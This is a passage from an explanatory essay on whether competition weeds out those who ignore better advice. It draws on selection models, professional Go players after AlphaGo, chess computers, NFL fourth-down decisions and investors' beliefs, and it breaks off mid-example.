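The model also leaves out disasters, because it assumes steady drift. If an event that the adviser had warned about, such as a cyberattack, destroys nine in ten non-deferring firms and no deferring firms, the non-deferring share falls from 50% to 9% at once. With a growth gap of 2%, the same fall would take 115 years. Rare large losses can therefore matter more than the average gap, and they are hard to estimate from a record of ordinary years. They can also fall on the deferring firms if the shared adviser misses the danger.

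Selection can keep many of the wrong firms when results fluctuate. Levinthal and Posen (2007), in *Myopia of Selection*, simulated 200 firms over 100 periods, with no new entrants. Each firm improved by changing one policy at a time, and its chance of surviving each period depended on its current performance relative to the best firm's. In the simplest version, firms had to put a change into practice to find out whether it worked, so their performance sometimes fell on the way up. When selection was weak enough to leave about half the firms alive, 41 of the 102 survivors did not belong among the best 102 of the original 200. Choosing the survivors by lottery would have produced about 50 such mistakes. Under strong selection, which removed about 95% of firms, 71% of the survivors did not belong among the same number of best firms, compared with roughly 95% under a lottery. Strong selection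 therefore improved on chance by more than weak selection did, but a larger share of its survivors were mistakes.

### Advice that costs money first

Good advice often begins with an expense, such as new machines or retraining. Suppose that following it costs a firm 5 points a year for three years, relative to a rival that ignores it, and then gains 5 points a year:

| End of year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
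|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative lead over the rival (points) | −5 | −10 | −15 | −10 | −5 | 0 | +5 |

The firm that followed the advice breaks even at the end of year six. A selector who compares the two firms' totals at the end of year four sees that it is 10 points behind and removes it. This mistake results from the feedback lag, and more competition makes it worse because an impatient selector acts sooner. A selector who looked only at the latest year's result would keep the right firm in year four but not in year three. A firm without the reserves to absorb a 15-point deficit may fail before anybody judges it.

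Levinthal and Posen's simulation gives a similar result. Some of their firms worked on only half of their problem until period 30, much as a start-up may perfect its product before thinking about marketing. These firms' performance at period 15 had a correlation of 0.27 with their performance at period 100, compared with 0.52 for firms that worked on the whole problem and tested changes before adopting them. When selection was weak, judging firms once at period 15 instead of continuously raised the rate of wrongly kept firms by 17% to 33%. Selection based on the last twenty periods of results instead of only the current one made more mistakes for three of the four kinds of firm, because old results were a poor guide to an improving firm's later performance.

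American factories that adopted AI seem to have gone through such a dip. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses census surveys for 2017 and 2021, so its evidence mostly concerns AI older than today's chatbots and agents. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with 1.3% lower productivity at first. A second method, meant to estimate the causal effect on businesses on the margin of adopting, put the loss at about 44%. Early adopters later grew faster on average, but only "conditional on survival", so this result leaves out the firms that the dip put out of business. McElheran and colleagues could not determine when the gains overtook the losses, which is the date that matters most for selection.

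### New entrants and changes of mind

In the growth model, the non-deferring share tends towards zero, but only because no new actors enter. Suppose instead that each year 100 firms of equal size enter an industry, half of them non-deferring, and that 8% of deferring firms and 10% of non-deferring firms close. These rates are plausible. *Reallocation in the Great Recession* (Foster, Grim and Haltiwanger, 2016) reports average exit of 8% and entry of 7% a year among US manufacturing plants between 1981 and 2010, with unproductive plants more likely to close.

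The mix of firms stops changing when, for each type, as many enter as fail each year. Fifty non-deferring firms enter each year and 10% of the existing ones fail, so their number settles at 500. Fifty deferring firms also enter each year, but 8% of the existing ones fail, so their number settles at 625. The non-deferring share is then 500/1,125, or 44%, and it stays there even though ignoring the advice makes a firm more likely to fail in any given year.

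| Non-deferring firms closing each year | Non-deferring firms switching each year | Deferring firms | Non-deferring firms | Non-deferring share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 625 | 500 | 44% |
| 20% | none | 625 | 250 | 29% |
| 10% | 10% | 938 | 250 | 21% |

The last two rows have the same number of non-deferring firms, because in both cases a fifth of them leave the group each year. But a firm that closes simply disappears, while one that switches adds to the deferring side. Imitation therefore changes the mix more than the same amount of exit does. More generally, if a fraction *q* of entrants are non-deferring, *a* and *b* are the exit rates of deferring and non-deferring firms, and *m* is the fraction of non-deferring firms that switch each year,

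non-deferring share = *qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b* + *m*).

Exit alone would bring the share of non-deferring firms down to 5% only if they closed at a rate of 152% a year, which means lasting about eight months on average. If only 6% of entrants were non-deferring, the original exit rates of 8% and 10% would be enough. So founders' beliefs when they start a company could matter more than how many non-deferring firms fail.

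Some evidence suggests that exit selects only weakly for fitness. *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'* (Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri, 2017) found that productive new US firms were more likely to survive, but that relative fitness explained only a modest part of the variation in exit. In their four-country comparison, Dosi and colleagues found that improvement within firms contributed more to productivity growth than shifts in market share between them. Some of that improvement was presumably imitation.

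### Would firms really switch?

The third row of the table assumes that a tenth of non-deferring firms switch every year and that no firm switches back. Both assumptions are generous. A firm may abandon good advice after a disappointing quarter, though *Cautious Exploitation* points out that such a quarter may reflect only temporary market conditions. If 4% of deferring firms stopped deferring each year, the non-deferring share would settle at 35% instead of 21%.

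People may also stop deferring for reasons other than results. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which groups had to reach a shared target to avoid a loss. Delegating the choices to artificial agents made the groups more successful, yet most participants said they would rather play for themselves. Han and colleagues suggest that the unequal gains within groups may be why.

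Published models of imitation also give reasons to doubt a constant rate of switching. In *Innovation and imitation* (2020), firms differ in quality and must pay to copy a better one. In the steady state, only the lowest-quality firms find it worth paying. If that carries over to advice, a firm slightly behind its deferring rivals might never switch. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (2022) proves that a behaviour which always earns less than an alternative can survive if imitation favours common behaviours or rare ones. For example, if managers mostly copy the first few firms they meet, overriding the software could persist because it is already common.

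The arithmetic behind the 44% result resembles an established kind of model. *A baseline model of industry evolution* (Winter, Kaniovski and Dosi, 2003) analyses industries in which firms differ persistently in their technology and grow at different rates, while new firms keep entering at random. That model is much richer than the arithmetic above, where every firm is the same size and entrants arrive at regular intervals, but both include differences between firms and constant turnover.

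### What the arithmetic leaves out

Several omissions could change the answer a great deal:

- Firms don't divide neatly into two kinds. A bank may defer on fraud and override on mortgages, and could move gradually from one to the other.
- The growth model follows sales and the entry model counts firms. If entrants start small and deferring firms keep growing, non-deferring firms could be 44% of firms but a far smaller part of the economy.
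- The adviser may improve, or rivals may learn to do without it, so *s* could change several times in the 147 years that a 2% gap requires.
- Closure isn't always failure, since a rival may buy a successful firm.

The model also leaves out frequency dependence, where a group's advantage changes with its share of the market. In a numerical example from Zhang's model of traders, disciplined traders profit from the mistakes of impulsive ones, who in turn benefit from the more accurate prices that disciplined trading brings. The disciplined traders' advantage is 0.6 − 1.6*x*, where *x* is their share of the market. Their share grows when it is below 37.5% and shrinks when it is above, so the market settles at 37.5% from any mixed starting point. If each group instead made conditions worse for the other, 37.5% would become a tipping point. Disciplined traders would take the whole market if they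 started above it, and impulsive traders would if disciplined traders started below it.

Zhang also considers what happens when AI makes disciplined trading cheaper. In the example, disciplined traders start with costs 0.4 higher than those of impulsive traders. As their costs fall, their share rises steadily, but the impulsive traders disappear only when disciplined trading costs 0.6 less than impulsive trading. These numbers, like the ones above, are invented, and Zhang leaves testing the model against trading data to future work.

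## Professional Go players after AlphaGo

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround more of the board than their opponent. China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have professional leagues, and the best players earn a good living. South Korea's Shin Jin-seo won about $920,000 in prizes in 2020. Competition is intense because every game has a loser, and games usually end within hours. Since 2017, professionals have also had free access to AI advisers that none of them can beat. If competition removes people who ignore better advice, professional Go should be one of the easiest places to see it happen.

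### An adviser for training only

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, by four games to one. DeepMind published an article about AlphaGo's algorithm but did not release the program, so other players couldn't train with it. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) dates players' access to a superhuman program to February 2017, when Leela, a public program, adopted a similar algorithm in an update and surpassed the best human players. A successor, Leela Zero, followed a few months later, and South Korea's national team trained with it.

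Go programs such as AlphaGo are far stronger than any human. Go players use the Elo scale, which converts the difference between two ratings into a chance of winning. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, notes that no human has passed 3,900, while DeepMind's researchers put a later version of AlphaGo at 5,185. Taken literally, that gap means the best human would win about one game in 1,600.

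For any position, a Go program displays several good moves, each with the probability of winning after it. When the player picks one, the program shows the best replies and the likely next few moves. It doesn't explain why a move is good, so a player who adopts the move is deferring to the program. Fanatical Futurist's *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (2026) describes professionals who train to copy the program's moves as closely as they can, even when they don't understand the reasons for them.

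Tournament rules forbid the programs during professional games, so players have to learn from the advice beforehand and decide alone at the board. The advice also fits the competition unusually well, because a Go program searches for the move most likely to win, and winning is the selection criterion. The fit was worse for the newspaper editor whose software maximised advertising.

### How much the players improved

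A program that can evaluate any move can also grade games from before it existed. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020)

An early study points out that the program grading the moves has to be stronger than the players, because a program of equal strength couldn't recognise moves better than its own.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) graded 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. They compared the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move chosen by KataGo, another superhuman program. A human move scores 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If the program's move would win 55% of the time and the human's 52%, the human's move scores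 97. Average quality, adjusted for who was playing, barely rose in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, then rose sharply.

Shin and colleagues also measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in earlier records. After 2016 this move came earlier in the game. They estimate that novel moves scored about 0.61 points below other moves before the programs arrived, and only 0.09 points below them afterwards. So the evidence that novelty itself improved play is fairly weak, and Shin and colleagues leave open whether it did. Players may simply have learned which departures from tradition were safe.

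Memorisation can't explain all of the improvement. About 60% of human moves differed from the program's choice, and those moves improved too. Players also improved on moves made just after an opponent had left the program's preferred line, and on moves later in the game, by which point 99% of games had reached positions with no precedent. Players seem to have learned something general from the advice, so they might keep some of the benefit if they stopped using the programs.

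Choi and colleagues graded the first 30 moves of 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019, before and after Leela's release, involving 1,241 professionals. Before the release, the average move lowered the player's winning probability by 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's best move. Afterwards, this loss shrank by 0.76 points on average, or about 30%, and players chose the program's favourite move more often. An earlier program, Crazy Stone, had produced no such improvement when it came out in 2015. It was much weaker than the professionals, so the quality of the advice probably mattered more than the extra practice.

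The gains differed by age and skill:

- Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points per move more than older players did.
- The weakest players reduced their losses by up to 49% and the top tenth by up to 45%, so the gap between them narrowed.

Choi and colleagues had no record of who used the programs, so they assumed that younger players used them more. Older players used them too, so the age comparison probably understates the benefit.

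Grading players with an AI closely related to the one they learned from might reward them for imitating its style, so results against human opponents are a better test. Younger players won 53.1% of their games against older ones in 2015–2016 and 58.5% in 2017–2019. With controls for rank and other differences, the estimated increase was 2.4 percentage points.

An individual player would have trouble noticing an advantage that small. The average player in the sample appeared in about 40 of these games over five years, so 2.4 percentage points amounts to about one extra win. By the two-standard-error rule, it would take roughly 1,700 games to tell such an advantage from luck. The result of a Go game shows clearly who won, but it is weak evidence of who trained well, and a football coach's results are even weaker evidence about a single call. Players get fast, clear feedback from the program,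 which grades every move as soon as they enter it.

A player who refused to use the programs at all would lose more. Suppose he kept his old openings while an equally good rival improved by the average 0.76 percentage points on each of 15 opening moves. His chance of beating that rival would fall from 50% to about 39%, and his chance of winning three knockout rounds in a row against such rivals would fall from 12.5% to about 6%. These estimates are probably too pessimistic, since the program calculates its probabilities as if both sides will play superbly for the rest of the game. But they suggest that refusers would decline over several seasons rather than disappear at once.

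### Chess players with and without computers

Chess offers a cleaner comparison because chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but were practically unavailable in the Soviet Union until 1989. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used this difference to study about 20,000 players and more than 500,000 tournament games between 1970 and 2000.

Western and Soviet players' ratings followed similar trends before 1977. Western players then gained an advantage, which disappeared after 1989. On average, access to chess computers raised ratings by about 11 Elo points, enough to increase a player's expected score in an even game from 50% to 51.6%. This average includes players who lived where the computers were sold but never bought one, so the effect of using one was probably larger.

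Early chess computers were weak, and only players weaker than the best available machine benefited from training with them. Players with few tournaments nearby gained more, which suggests that the computers substituted for scarce human opponents. But the machines rarely made careless mistakes, so people who trained with them became worse at exploiting such mistakes in human opponents. Practising with a machine could therefore weaken a skill that competition rewards, even in a closed game with a clear objective.

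Soviet players didn't choose to do without the adviser, so their experience is evidence of how much lacking it hurt them, but not of who would have refused it. They also caught up once they had access. Their 11-point disadvantage lasted 12 years but evidently did not remove them from international chess.

### Did players switch or leave?

Most of the evidence from Go points to imitation. Both Shin's and Choi's analyses adjust for the identity of each player, so the improvement they report comes from the same people playing better, not from strong newcomers replacing weak players. The adjustment isn't perfect, because players who failed to improve may have stopped appearing in later years, which would make the programs look more helpful than they were. But the improvement began soon after Leela's release, well before a generation of professionals could have been replaced.

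Changes in openings fit the same account. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often humans choose the same move as a program. Beheim studied 118,348 games going back to 1600 and found that the mix of first and second moves shifted abruptly in 2018, after which the pace of change returned to its earlier level. The profession seems to have adjusted quickly to new information. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) reports that, in professional games up to 2026, the positions players build have become more like those of the programs.

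Professionals were used to copying authorities. Beheim describes an opening move that was growing in popularity and had a respectable record of wins. In 1996 the great player Go Seigen criticised it, and it vanished from professional play shortly afterwards. The programs had an even better claim to authority, and the leading players accepted it early. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that Ke Jie, then the world number one, lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017 and concluded that "computers tell us that humans are completely wrong".

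Much less is known about what happened to any professionals who refused to follow. None of these studies measures whether players who made little use of the programs fell in rank or retired sooner. That would require data on how each player trained, which Choi and colleagues say are not available. Beheim calls the programs "ubiquitous in serious study", and Fanatical Futurist says that competing professionally without AI is now essentially impossible. Both descriptions suggest that few refusers are left to study, but that could be because everyone switched or because the refusers left the profession.

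Researchers also can't identify players who reject AI advice by looking for moves that differ from the program's. Live in the Future, a secondary source, reports that Shin Jin-seo matches the program's first choice on 37.5% of moves, compared with an average of 28.5% for professionals. He studies with KataGo every morning and links his rise to world number one to its improvement around 2020. He can't consult it during a game, so most of his departures from its first choice presumably reflect the limits of memory and calculation. A player might also deliberately choose a slightly worse move to reach a position that the opponent hasn't studied.

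The closest evidence on non-users comes from the South Korean army. *Computers and chess masters* (*Computers and chess masters*)

 summarises a study of Go players who had no access to the programs while they were serving. They did not improve significantly, whereas their peers with access did. This supports the view that the programs caused the improvement. But the soldiers' lack of access was involuntary and temporary, and the summary doesn't say whether it damaged their careers.

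Japan is another partial comparison. Interest in AlphaGo was much lower there than in China or South Korea, and Choi and colleagues cite an expert who attributes the slower adoption partly to a view of Go as an art form. Chinese and South Korean players improved more than Japanese players. If Japanese players had then lost places in international tournaments, this would be some evidence of selection, but Choi and colleagues compare the quality of moves and do not follow rankings or retirements.

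The best-known departure was Lee Sedol's. According to the headline of a 2019 interview with the news agency Yonhap, listed in the *‘AlphaGo’ directory*, he quit because he was unable to beat AI players. His case doesn't fit the displacement story, because he was driven out by the strength of the AI itself rather than by rivals who took better advice. Deferring to the AI would not have changed its strength.

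Researchers could settle more of this with existing data. Gaessler and Piezunka note that most of the chess players in their records either stopped competing before 2000 or started after 1970, so researchers could compare how quickly Western and Soviet players left. In Go, they could check whether the players whose moves improved least after 2017 later played fewer tournament games. This would include players who cut back on competing without formally retiring, but it would not show whether they had refused the advice or tried it and learned little.

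Even if no professionals refused to train with AI programs, competition could still have had an effect. Go is zero-sum, so when everybody improves equally, nobody wins more often. But a player who stopped training with the programs would fall behind as others learned new openings. Competition can therefore keep people deferring to AI even when deference no longer gives anyone an advantage. It may also make them more alike. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025), a study of professional games from 2003 to 2021, concluded that AI advanced knowledge of Go while reducing diversity.

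All this happened under a rule that bars players from consulting AI during a game. Some chess tournaments allow it. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, compared the same players in conventional chess, in "centaur" chess, where humans play with a computer's help, and in tournaments between chess engines. They found that adopting AI made humans' traditional competitive abilities obsolete. Like centaur players, a firm's managers can usually consult software when they make a decision, so they could follow its advice without learning anything from it.

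## American football coaches and the fourth-down calculation

The National Football League (NFL) is about as competitive as professional Go, yet for decades its coaches ignored published advice on the fourth-down decision, a simple choice that comes up in every game. They began following the advice much more often in about 2017.

A team with the ball has four plays, called downs, in which to advance it ten yards. If it succeeds, it gets four more. If it is still short after three, it has to decide what to do with the fourth. It can punt, which means kicking the ball far downfield to the opponent. If it is close enough, it can try to kick a field goal, worth three points. Or it can "go for it" by running an ordinary play to gain the remaining yards. A team that succeeds keeps the ball and may go on to score a touchdown, usually worth seven points. A team that fails hands over the ball on the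 spot, often much closer to its own goal line than a punt would have left it. The head coach normally makes the choice within seconds. ("Fourth and 2" means fourth down with two yards still to gain.)

### What a position is worth

*Do Firms Maximize?*, by the economist David Romer (2005), used the fourth-down decision to test the claim that competition makes firms maximise, for which he quoted Alchian and Friedman. He chose football because the aim is clear, the decision recurs constantly and anyone can look up what other teams did.

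To compare the options, he needed to know what it is worth to have the ball at each place on the field. He defined the value *V* of a situation as the average number of points by which the team with the ball will outscore an equally good opponent from then on. The value of one situation depends on the value of the next:

*V*(now) = average of [points scored before the next situation ± *V*(next)],

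with a plus sign if the team still has the ball and a minus sign if the opponent has it. Romer solved this for 101 situations at once, using the first quarters of 732 games from 1998 to 2000. He chose first quarters because the score and the clock hardly affect strategy that early.

A team starting a new set of downs on its own 1-yard line can expect to be outscored by 1.6 points. The expected margin reaches zero at about the team's own 15-yard line and then rises by about a point every 18 yards. After scoring, a team has to kick the ball to its opponent, which gives the opponent an average advantage of 0.6 points, so a touchdown is worth a net 6.4 points and a field goal 2.4.

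Suppose a team has fourth down two yards from the opponent's goal line. A field goal is almost certain and worth 2.4. If the team goes for the touchdown and fails, the opponent gets the ball two yards from its own goal line, which is such a bad position that it is worth about 1.5 points to the team that failed. With a probability *p* of scoring, going for it is therefore better if

6.4*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*) > 2.4,

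or if *p* is above about 18%. The actual success rate was about 45%. Going for it raised a team's chance of winning the game by about 3 percentage points, which is a lot for a single play. Teams in Romer's sample faced this choice nine times and kicked every time.

Elsewhere on the field, teams went for it too rarely for Romer to estimate their chances directly, so he used 4,733 third-down plays instead. He calculated that a team in its own half should go for it with up to about four yards to gain. Near the opponent's 33-yard line, where a field goal is long and a punt gains little, it should go for it with up to nearly ten. Coaches went for it on only 9 of the 1,604 fourth downs where kicking was better, but they kicked on 959 of the 1,068 where going for it was better.

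The few fourth-down attempts that coaches did make didn't turn out unusually well, as they should have if coaches had known something about their players that the averages left out. Romer also looked at what followed 636 very bad plays and found that teams did no worse than usual, which is evidence against coaches' worry that a failed attempt will demoralise the team.

### Too small to see in the standings

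Romer estimated that better fourth-down decisions would win a team about one more game every three seasons. This was a rough extrapolation from first quarters. Comparing the win rates of teams that went for it and teams that kicked would not have given a better estimate, because teams that go for it are usually already losing.

*What was lost?* (Yam and Lopez 2019) dealt with this problem by matching. It used fourth downs from 2004 to 2016 on which a public tool, the *New York Times*'s "4th Down Bot", recommended going for it. Teams had kicked on 71% of them. Yam and Lopez paired 7,698 of these kicks with plays on which another team went for it with the same distance to gain, a similar chance of winning and a similar amount of time left. They also matched on how likely a team in that situation was to go for it, given the score, the weather, the strength of both teams and other factors. In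 one pair, Atlanta punted on fourth and 2 and its chance of winning fell by 2.4 percentage points, while New England went for it in a similar position and succeeded, which raised its chance of winning by 8.5 points.

Across all pairs, including those where the attempt failed, going for it was better by 1.9 percentage points. The average club gave up about 4.7 wins over 13 seasons, or roughly 0.4 a season. The estimate depends on the model used to calculate the chance of winning, since one of the two models gave 3.6 wins and the other 5.9. It also assumes that only one club changed its strategy. If several clubs had changed, each would have gained less.

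An owner could hardly have noticed such a gain. A team with an even chance in each of 16 games wins eight on average, with a standard deviation of √(16 × ½ × ½) = 2. After *n* seasons, better fourth-down decisions add 0.4*n* wins, while the standard deviation due to luck is 2√*n*. The gain reaches two standard errors when

0.4*n* = 2 × 2√*n*, so *n* = 100 seasons.

Even this assumes that the owner knows how many games the team would have won otherwise. Comparing the team with one equally good rival would take 200 seasons, because the rival's luck also varies.

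Romer reports that more than 20% of coaches left their jobs each year, which implies an average tenure of less than five seasons. Over five seasons, a coach who made better fourth-down decisions would still win fewer games than an equally able traditional coach about 35% of the time. Records of individual plays showed the advantage of those decisions much more clearly, but someone had to analyse them.

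### Why owners did not correct it

All the clubs were too cautious, so none fell behind a better-advised rival. Selection requires variation, as Alchian pointed out, and the clubs varied very little. Less caution would have helped New Orleans the least of any club in Yam and Lopez's study, but even New Orleans would probably have won another game or two over the 13 seasons.

Losing could not have removed a club either, because the NFL has no relegation. The same 32 clubs have played every season since 2002, and the league helps its worst performers by giving them the first choice of new players each year. Any selection therefore had to work through the hiring and firing of coaches.

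That market was competitive. Coaches earned about $3 million a year when Romer wrote, and owners replaced them readily. But an owner can see a failed gamble much more easily than a needless punt. As Marginal Revolution's *Do football teams punt too much?* (2004) put it, after a punt "no one sees the first down you didn't make". A coach who punts and loses can blame the players, but he may have to defend a failed fourth-down attempt on television. As Alchian said of business conventions, those who depart from the usual rule have no excuse if they fail.

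More pressure may even have made the decisions worse. In *Decision-making on the hot seat and the short list*, Owens and Roach (2018) used preseason information to estimate how likely college football head coaches were to be fired or promoted at the end of each season. Coaches in greater danger of being fired went for it on fourth down less often, and those with better prospects of promotion went for it more. Some of this could reflect the quality of their teams, since a weak team is more likely to fail. But Owens and Roach conclude that coaches at risk of being fired were more likely to make decisions that reduced their chances of winning. Threatening to fire a coach for losing may therefore lead the coach to avoid blame and lose slightly more often.

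### The case for the coaches

A coach who overrides a model isn't always ignoring better advice. Modern models estimate the chance of winning after each option. In *Analytics, have some humility*, Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2025) argue that analysts trust these estimates too much. They trained their own model on about 230,000 first-down plays, but the plays came from only 4,101 games, and all the plays in a game share one result.

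To measure the uncertainty, Brill and colleagues refitted their model to 101 resampled versions of football history and counted how often the recommendation stayed the same. In a 2023 game between New England and Indianapolis, going for it was a strong choice under a well-known public model, worth 3.6 percentage points of win probability. Brill and colleagues put the gain at 1.1 points, with a 90% interval from −4 to 5, and the field goal was the better choice in 44% of their refitted models. They were confident about 48% of fourth-down decisions from 2018 to 2022 and found another 27% too uncertain to call.

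A model can also be biased towards going for it. *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes two reasons that other researchers have found. Good teams go for it more often, so past success rates overstate an average team's chances. Public records also round distances to whole yards, so two inches and 71 inches both appear as "fourth and 1", although the coach can see the difference.

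These are good reasons to forgive many individual kicks, but they don't explain the overall pattern, which is too lopsided to result from honest uncertainty. Among the decisions about which Brill and colleagues were confident, coaches chose correctly 91% of the time when they should have kicked but only 49% of the time when they should have gone for it.

Coaches may simply dislike risk. Sandholtz and colleagues assumed that coaches choose well given their tastes, and inferred those tastes from their decisions. In their model a coach picks a quantile *τ* and chooses the option with the best result at that point in the range of outcomes, rather than the one with the best average result. If *τ* is 0.3, he compares the options by the result that each has a 70% chance of beating. On fourth and 4 at the opponent's 38-yard line, the favoured option changes from punting to a field goal to going for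 it as *τ* rises. Coaches' decisions from 2014 to 2022 fitted low values of *τ*, especially in their own half.

The exception was teams in the opponent's half with less than a 5% chance of winning, whose coaches took about as much risk as the model recommended. Coaches also moved closer to its recommendations as time ran out and their teams fell further behind. This may be because a coach who is about to lose anyway has little blame left to avoid.

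The method can't distinguish a dislike of risk from a mistake about the odds, since both lead to a kick. But a dislike of risk would be a poor justification to give a team's owner because, as Romer points out, a game ends in a win or a loss, so even someone who hates losing should maximise the chance of winning. Early in a game, with a yard to gain between the opponent's 35- and 40-yard lines, a punt left a team with about a 51% chance of winning. Going for it raised that chance to 57% if it worked and lowered it to 47% if it didn't, for an average of about 53%. Coaches went for it only about half the time. To be indifferent between punting and going for it, a coach would have to give a fall in the chance of winning about three times as much weight as an equal rise.

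### The change after 2017

Romer proposed a test of why coaches were so cautious. Better data and analysis would gradually move them towards the recommended choices if they were trying to win but relied on faulty intuition, but would not change their choices if the cause was that coaches, owners or fans disliked watching a gamble fail.

For a long time, coaches did not change their fourth-down decisions. Marginal Revolution claimed in 2004 that Romer's work was influencing professional football, but Yam and Lopez found no upward trend between 2004 and 2016 in how often teams went for it. Researchers had been publishing similar advice since the 1970s, so the delay was around forty years.

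Then attempts rose quickly. In the table below, the figures for 2004, 2014 and 2024 come from Fox Sports' *Why NFL Offenses Are Going For It on Fourth Down* (2025), and those for 2019 from NBC Sports' *fourth down conversions way up this year* (2020). The 2025 figures are the sum of the team totals in *2025 Offensive and Defensive Fourth Down Conversion Rates*. The per-game rates account for the longer season the NFL introduced in 2021.

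| Season | Fourth-down attempts | Attempts per team per game | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 456 | 0.89 | 48% |
| 2014 | 451 | 0.88 | 46% |
| 2019 | 609 | 1.19 | 45% |
| 2024 | 766 | 1.41 | 57% |
| 2025 | 886 | 1.63 | 55% |

These totals include desperate attempts by losing teams, but desperation can't explain the increase. Fox Sports counted attempts from inside a team's own 40-yard line before the fourth quarter, when a coach still has a real choice, and found 9 in 1994 and 67 in 2024. On fourth and 1, teams went for it 42% of the time in 2014 and 71% in 2024. Punts have also fallen to a record low, but that is weaker evidence because new kickoff rules and better kickers have made punting less necessary.

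The increase supports Romer's second explanation, that coaches had misjudged the odds. But it isn't conclusive, because coaches may also face less blame now for a failed attempt. Once most coaches go for it on fourth and 1, a coach has to justify punting rather than trying and failing.

### Dismissals, hires, imitation or analysts

If owners had been replacing cautious coaches with bold ones because the bold ones won, this would be selection of the kind Friedman described. But an owner who simply copied the most successful teams in 2025 would have told his coach to kick more often. The ten teams with the most fourth-down attempts that season won 36% of their games, and the ten with the fewest won 62%. Seattle made only 12 attempts and won 14 of its 17 games. The main reason for this pattern is probably that losing teams have to gamble.

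The Lethbridge Herald's *NFL's fourth-down revolution and new rules lead to record-low punts in 2025* (2025), an Associated Press report, dates the change in fourth-down decisions to the 2017 season, when going for it aggressively helped Philadelphia win the Super Bowl, the league's championship game. The win may have given other coaches an example to cite when an attempt failed, although one title is almost no statistical evidence for a strategy.

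The speed of the change suggests that coaches already in their jobs changed their behaviour. NBC Sports reported that teams went for it on fewer than half of fourth-and-1 plays in 2017 but on 69% early in the 2020 season. If a fifth of coaches left each year, as in Romer's period, about half of the 2017 coaches were still in their jobs in 2020. If those coaches had not changed, the new ones would have had to go for it nearly 90% of the time to produce the 69% average. This seems unlikely, given that the whole league had reached only 71% by 2024.

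Kansas City's Andy Reid is one coach who visibly changed. According to Sports Illustrated's *How Andy Reid Influenced Wild-Card Games* (2026), he made between 10 and 20 fourth-down attempts in every season from 2018 to 2024, then 32 in 2025, at the age of 67. But his team also had a losing record that year, so he had more reason to gamble.

New hires spread the practice as well. Ben Johnson was an assistant to Dan Campbell, whose Detroit team made more fourth-down attempts than any other between 2021 and 2025. WTOP's *NFL's wild-card weekend was full of fourth-down fun and folly* (2026) describes how Johnson brought Detroit's approach to Chicago as head coach. He went for it six times in his first playoff game, failed four times and won. Smith's *Ben Johnson is going for it on fourth down* (2026) reports that by late October 2026 he was going for it even more often than Campbell. A club that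 hires such a coach changes the league's mix of coaches, even if the owner fired his predecessor for an unrelated reason.

Journalists usually credit analysts with the decline in punting. NBC Sports' *Punts are at an all-time low* says coaches "have learned the analytics". By 2020 the league employed Lopez, the co-author of the study of lost wins, in its data department. But the *New York Times* tool had offered free recommendations since 2013 with no visible effect, so access to the advice wasn't enough. Analysts on a club's staff may have been more persuasive than a newspaper. Testing this would require comparing clubs that hired analysts early with clubs that hired them late, which none of these sources does.

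In October 2026 Campbell said that he doesn't "do a big study on fourth downs" and acts on what he believes in, according to Smith (2026), in *Dan Campbell*. If so, the coach best known for doing what the analysts recommend isn't deferring to them. The number of attempts is a poor measure of deference, and a low number doesn't show that a coach is ignoring the analysts. PFF, which sells football statistics, compares teams' decisions from 2021 to 2025 with those of its own model in *Identifying the NFL's most and least aggressive teams on fourth down*. Seattle made the fewest attempts but agreed with the model 79.8% of the time, the second-highest rate in the league. Chicago made the fifth-most attempts but had one of the lowest rates of agreement, 73.9%.

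Following the advice did not make a coach's job safe, either. Buffalo had the highest rate of agreement with PFF's model and Cleveland the third-highest, yet both clubs changed coaches after the 2025 season. Buffalo had won 12 of its 17 games and Cleveland 5.

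## Investors with inaccurate beliefs

In a financial market, an investor who forecasts better than others makes money at their expense and then has more to invest. This happens whether or not anyone notices the better forecasts, whereas a football club's owner has to judge whether a coach decides well, which luck makes very hard. Economists have therefore proved more about selection among investors than among any other group. Their models contain no advisers, but an investor who ignores a better forecast is one whose beliefs are less accurate than they could be.

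*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) traces the argument to economists such as Paul Cootner. He wrote in 1964 that traders who consistently forecast well would accumulate wealth, so their forecasts would have a growing influence on the price. In its full form, the market selection hypothesis holds that in the long run only investors with accurate beliefs have significant wealth, and that prices are right because these investors set them.

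### A bet on a 60% chance

The main proofs assume *complete markets*, in which investors can trade a separate claim on every possible future event. The simplest claim pays £1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Investors can buy the claim if they think the event is more likely than the price implies, or sell it if they think the event is less likely.

Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening in each period. One investor knows this, while her rival believes the chance is 50% and never changes his mind. They start with equal wealth and save the same fraction of it. Both have logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of consumption is worth the same to them, so they divide their bets in proportion to their beliefs.

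1. She puts 60% of her investment on the event and 40% against it. He puts 50% on each.
2. The price of a claim is the average of the investors' beliefs, weighted by wealth. A claim on the event therefore costs 55p at first, and a claim against it 45p.
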